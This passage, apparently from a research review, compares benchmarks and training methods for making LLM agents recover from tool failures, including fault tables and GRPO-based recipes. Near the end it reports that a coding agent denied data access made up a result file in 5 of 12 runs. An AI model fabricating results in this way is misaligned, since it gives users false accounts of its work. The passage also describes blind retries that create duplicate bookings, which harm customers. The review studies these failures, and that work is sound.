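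| Main result | Ratio of at least 0.95 for 12 of 15 agents | Small to very large losses, depending on the fault | Average score down 60% |

Differences between the models tested can't explain the whole gap, because two of the studies tested GPT-5.5. Its fault ratio was 1.00 in the Princeton study but about 0.61 in ToolMaze. There, it completed 71.5% of clean tasks but only 43.56% on average across the four kinds of fault, even with a prompt that warned about failures.

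The kind of task doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. *Bench2Robust* also includes customer-service tasks, and tool failures lowered performance in 69 of its 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Some of its tool failures are permanent, unlike those in the Princeton study.

Persistence and visibility are the best-supported explanations, because ToolMaze varies them while keeping the models and tasks the same. These success rates are in per cent, and the runs with faults used the warning prompt.

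| Model | Clean | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.25 | 75.50 | 39.50 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.50 | 43.25 | 34.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.50 | 44.25 | 25.25 | 9.25 | 9.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.50 | 48.75 | 24.00 | 9.50 | 6.00 |

Under explicit transient faults, which most resemble Princeton's, three of the four models kept at least 94% of their clean success rate, so the two studies largely agree where they test similar things. When the fault was permanent, all four models kept only 45% to 62% of their clean success rate. Three of them did even worse under a silent fault that a single retry would have cleared. The prompt also matters. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 49% of tasks with explicit transient faults.

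Much of the 60% drop that Iannillo and colleagues found probably occurred because the agents had no other way to complete the task, but no experiment has repeated their faults and tasks with only that changed. ToolMaze comes closest, but its tasks with alternative tools also differ in length and structure from those without.

Studies disagree less about changes of format. In *ToolRobustBench*, models' average success was 0.979 on clean tasks and 0.918 when the tool interface changed. The ratio, 0.94, is well within Princeton's range. Average success fell to 0.688 when the benchmark disturbed the tools' environment, and to 0.455 when it corrupted their output.

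### Differences that nobody has isolated

The fault injection rate varies widely between studies, and none tests different rates on the same agents while holding persistence constant. A given rate also produces more faults in longer tasks.

The scaffold can affect how a model recovers even when the error message stays the same. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, they kept the error note and advice identical but changed how the scaffold presented them in the conversation. Llama models often stopped when the failed call was missing from the history, but avoided this failure when the call stayed and the note arrived in a new user message. The software gave identical output for identical input, so chance can't explain the difference.

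In the same study, six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters received a transient error in an ordinary tool message. Five of them retried the call at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did. A scaffold that retries automatically would hide this weakness. These are fairly small models, and the size of the effect in frontier models is an open question.

Differences in scoring may also widen the gap. A correct report of an outage earned almost no credit in the study by Iannillo and colleagues, but it counts as success in ToolMaze when no other route exists. A tester could measure the effect of scoring by applying each study's rules to the same set of runs, without running the agents again.

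All of these studies used models released before October 2026. *AgentPerturb* tests the newest ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but it doesn't make tools fail during a run. Its low losses for those two models therefore don't show how they would handle a permanent outage or a false tool result.

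## Which changes make agents more robust?

Researchers have made agents more robust by training them on tasks with added disturbances, letting them practise recovery, and changing how the scaffold handles errors. Many gains are below 15 percentage points, and the largest come from some of the weakest comparisons.

Whether a fix works can help explain why an agent failed. SchemaShield-Lite's specific error messages and ToolMaze's warning prompt both helped without any training, so some models already had the skill and needed only a cue to use it. When training helps, the model may have lacked the skill or learned a bad habit. Both kinds of fix may work only on the fault they were built for, so they also need testing on other faults.

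### Twenty-two disturbances in *AgentRobustBench*

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) disturbs 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways. It links each kind of disturbance to a bug report or a published study, though for four kinds the evidence concerns only a related problem. In one bug report, OpenAI's agent kit froze when two MCP servers offered tools with the same name.

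The tests covered 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Average accuracy on the clean tasks was 66%. The last column gives the average loss in percentage points.

| What changes | Kinds | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | Typing errors in the request | 3 |
| Tool list | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 15 |
| Tool metadata | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name and a higher cost in its description | 41 |
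| Tool execution | 6 | The first call returns a timeout or an error code | 29 |

No model lost as much as 5 points from changes in wording, averaged across typing errors and harmless paraphrases. Typing errors alone lowered scores by 3 to 13 points.

The measured loss from misleading metadata is probably an overestimate. In two of the six kinds of misleading metadata, the correct tool has an abbreviated name, such as `mut_type.find` next to `mutation_type.find`. The request in the published example gives no reason to prefer the abbreviated tool. o4-mini lost about 60 points on these two kinds and 10 to 16 on the other four. Without the two kinds, the average loss across all models falls from 41 points to 31.

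The execution test gives the agent one turn to recover, and only a correct tool call counts as success. This scoring makes sense after a timeout, but not after a 401 error (rejected credentials), where an agent that reports the problem still scores zero. o4-mini succeeded in 62% of tasks after a timeout but only 10% after a 401. Some of the runs scored as failures may have been sensible decisions to stop.

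### Training on disturbed examples

Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a recipe they call ToolRL-DR. It adapts ToolRL, a public recipe for training tool use:

1. Take ToolRL's 4,000 or so clean examples and disturb each one's wording, tool list or metadata. Leave out execution errors.
2. Have the model write four answers to each example.
3. Give each answer up to one point for its format and up to three for the right tool and arguments.
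4. Compare the four rewards, and adjust the model to make the better answers more likely.

The comparison in step 4 comes from a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

```
advantage of answer i = (reward of i − average reward of the group)
                        / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It took a little over nine hours on two workstation GPUs. The table compares the trained model with the original model and with ToolRL's own model, which had the same training on clean examples.

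| Test | Before training | Clean examples | Disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Misleading metadata | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| First call fails | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on disturbed examples instead of clean ones reduced the loss after a failed call from 31.5 points to 23.1, or by about 27%, even though the training included no execution errors. Accuracy on clean tasks didn't fall.

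However, the original model had lost only 23.7 points, so training on clean examples had made it worse at recovering. Training on disturbed examples mostly avoided this. Supervised training harmed recovery far more. A 3B model trained to copy clean examples succeeded in only 2% of the tasks where its first call failed.

Zhou and colleagues think the disturbed examples made the model more persistent, and its failures fit this explanation. Out of 1,194 runs with a failed first call, the model gave up without another call in about 240, down from 380. Wrong second calls rose only from 428 to about 462, so most of the extra retries were correct.

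Persistence isn't always useful, though. About a fifth of the total improvement on execution errors came from 401 errors, where the success rate rose from 10.6% to 21.6%, but in real use most of those retries would achieve nothing.

Another experiment tested whether training on other disturbances helps a model handle misleading metadata. Training only on disturbed wording and tool lists raised accuracy from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading metadata in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. A little over a third of the gain therefore carried over from other disturbances, and the rest required training on misleading metadata itself. These results come from one small model, and larger models may gain less or more.

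### Mixing noisy and clean practice

*Learning to Act under Noise* tested a similar idea on longer tasks with simulated users. Its training method, NoisyAgent, has Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B attempt each task 64 times. At first, all the attempts are free of noise. Another language model then adds user and tool noise to some of them, of much the same kinds as in *AgentNoiseBench*.

The method makes the noise harder and more frequent once the model's success rate with noise is within five points of its success rate without it. At most half of the attempts are noisy. The method calculates advantages separately for noisy and clean attempts, so a good noisy attempt isn't penalized by comparison with easier clean ones.

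The fairest comparison is with GSPO, the same type of reinforcement learning without noise. Averaged over six areas of *AgentNoiseBench*, noisy training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 22.1% to 25.9% and Qwen3-32B's from 27.5% to 32.1%. On clean versions of the benchmarks, the average gains were only 1.3 and 1.8 points, but both models improved in all six areas.

The larger gains don't show how the agents would handle an unfamiliar disturbance, because the training and the test used such similar noise. The clean results are better evidence that the training did more than prepare the agents for this test.

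Adding noise to every attempt did harm. On delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Training | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed, with fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixed, with rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Keeping some attempts clean mattered much more than raising the difficulty gradually. With noise everywhere, the model learned little even about clean tasks.

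On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B made fewer tool calls after training with noise than after training without it (11.4 versus 13.7 per run), but its output was nearly twice as long (4,248 versus 2,180 tokens). It also wrote about twice as much on clean tasks. Reasoning tokens, which were counted separately, changed little. An operator would therefore save some tool calls but pay for longer replies even on clean tasks.

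### Practising on the model's own mistakes

Ordinary GRPO can fail to teach recovery. If every attempt at a task fails and gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns such failures into new exercises.

When the model being trained makes a wrong tool call, another model writes an error message. The original conversation, the wrong call and the message become a training exercise. The model makes several fresh attempts to recover, and GRPO compares them. The software uses the newest mistakes first because the model soon stops making its old ones as it learns.

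The model that writes the messages has access to the correct call but is instructed not to reveal it. Two reviewers judged 96 of 100 sampled messages to be free of leaks. But one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message specifies `OPEN` as the value a parameter expects, which is more help than many real tools give.

On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B scored 46.75% with this method and 42.75% with ordinary GRPO. Its recovery rate after an error rose by 5.7 points on average, and its success rate in runs without errors rose by 1.75 points, so learning to recover did not visibly harm ordinary tool use.

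The method needs more training than ordinary GRPO. It made 432 updates, of which 234 were ordinary GRPO updates. When Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO 432 updates as well, it scored only 41.75%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Much of the gain comes from the content of the error messages, since the method scored 44.00% when every mistake got the same generic message.

In a file-handling task, for example, the original model kept repeating invalid calls after an error. The model trained with ordinary GRPO invented a parameter for the command that lists files. The model trained on its own mistakes searched for the missing file, then corrected its call.

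The gains extended to tools outside the training set. On τ-bench, success rose from 39.1% to 51.3% in retail tasks and from 36.0% to 40.0% in airline tasks. However, another variant of GRPO did better on two of the three parts of τ²-Bench. These exercises also start from the model's own wrong calls, so they don't teach it what to do when a correct call fails because the tool is broken.

### Training with a list of known failures

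In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on examples of tool failures. They injected faults into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, which gave them over 50,000 training examples. The finished agent also has a list of more than 55 failures, each with a recommended response. When a tool fails, the software applies the response for the most similar failure on the list.

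Gemma-3-12B's reported recovery rate rose from 23.75% of failures before training to 89.68% with the full system. Without the list, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures, so the list accounted for a large part of the improvement. Removing the list lowered Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate even more, from 79.8% to 48.6%.

The paper's efficiency score is one divided by the average number of steps per task. Gemma's score fell from 0.476 to 0.312, meaning its average rose from about 2.1 steps to 3.2. An agent that gives up early takes few steps, so some of the increase may be the steps normally needed to finish the task. The main test mixes clean and faulty runs and doesn't report them separately, so any harm to clean performance would be hard to see.

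GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for training, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agent may have partly learned to produce what GPT-5 rates highly. The evidence on unfamiliar failures is also doubtful. Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates of 79.8%, 89.7%, 94.7% and 96.1% for four models on errors absent from the list. These rates match those from the main test to one decimal place, so they are unlikely to come from a separate experiment.

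### Checking before a retry

Training an agent to be persistent can cause damage if a call that seems to have failed may already have taken effect. Suppose an airline's server books a seat to Boston, but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that retries after the timeout books a second seat.

The scaffold can prevent this without any change to the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put software around each tool that checks the real state before it retries:

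```
if the reply is missing or unclear:
    wait, then look for the booking
    booking found      → report success and don't call again
    booking not found  → call again with the same key
    still unclear      → wait and look again
```

The key identifies the action, and a server that supports such keys treats two calls with the same key as one. A retry then doesn't create a second booking if the first appears only after the check. The check has to be specific, because an agent that looks for any booking in the customer's name could mistake an old trip to Denver for the new one to Boston.

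The experiment used Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 simulated runs of two business tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The table shows the results at the highest fault level, with 25 runs for each task and method.

| Task | Method | Success | Runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Retry immediately | 64% | 72% |
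| Customer | Check first | 100% | 20% |
| Invoice | Retry immediately | 96% | 76% |
| Invoice | Check first | 100% | 20% |

On the invoice task, runs with immediate retries almost always ended with a correct invoice, but three quarters of them repeated an action.

The comparison favors the new method because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking. An agent with neutral instructions might sometimes have checked on its own. In a separate test on the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tried checking without ever retrying. This succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for retrying immediately, so most of the benefit came from the check.

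Each unclear reply leads to an extra read and some waiting, but the study doesn't measure either. Someone also has to write a check for every kind of action. Runs without faults should be unaffected because a clear reply needs no check, but the study didn't test any such runs.

### Moving the error message

Changing how the scaffold presents an error can also change how an agent responds. Woo and colleagues built a layer that leaves the failed call in the history and adds a user message after it. The message repeats the error and gives one sentence of advice. For a temporary fault, the advice is that the same call should succeed on a second try. For an error the agent can't fix, the advice is to tell the user.

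The layer raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success rate on transient faults rose from 3% to 43%. The layer had no detectable effect on tasks without faults. It also made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores the final state after several turns, possibly because fixing one decision is not enough to change the result of such a long task.

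ToolMaze measured the gain from the advice and its position together. In a more controlled test, the same advice appeared either at the end of the tool result or in a new message that repeated the error. The new message worked better for 10 of 13 models, so position seems to matter.

Removing the failed call from the history can keep an agent from stopping when it should. When an error couldn't be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original error message. It stopped in only 2% when a note replaced the failed call, but in 100% when the call stayed and the note followed it.

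A small test shows the value of stopping when a service refuses a coding agent access to data it needs. Without the layer, the agent made up a result file in 5 of 12 runs, while with it, the agent reported the problem in all 12 and made up nothing. When the service failed only temporarily, Qwen3-32B completed all six tasks with the layer and three without it, while Qwen3-8B completed two with it and three without. A difference of one task is too small to show that the layer harmed Qwen3-8B.

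The added computation is modest. In real coding histories, the model typically had to reprocess about 1,100 prompt tokens after an error. Wrong advice is a greater danger, because a message that recommends a retry could cause the double booking described above. Woo and colleagues would therefore restrict retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

Their layer also has to infer the type of error from the error message. They set its rules before looking at ToolMaze, so this is a fair test on unfamiliar messages. The layer gave the right advice for 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A version given the exact type of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool result, which is the weaker position for most models. Tool developers could supply much of that information by stating in each error message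 whether a retry can help.
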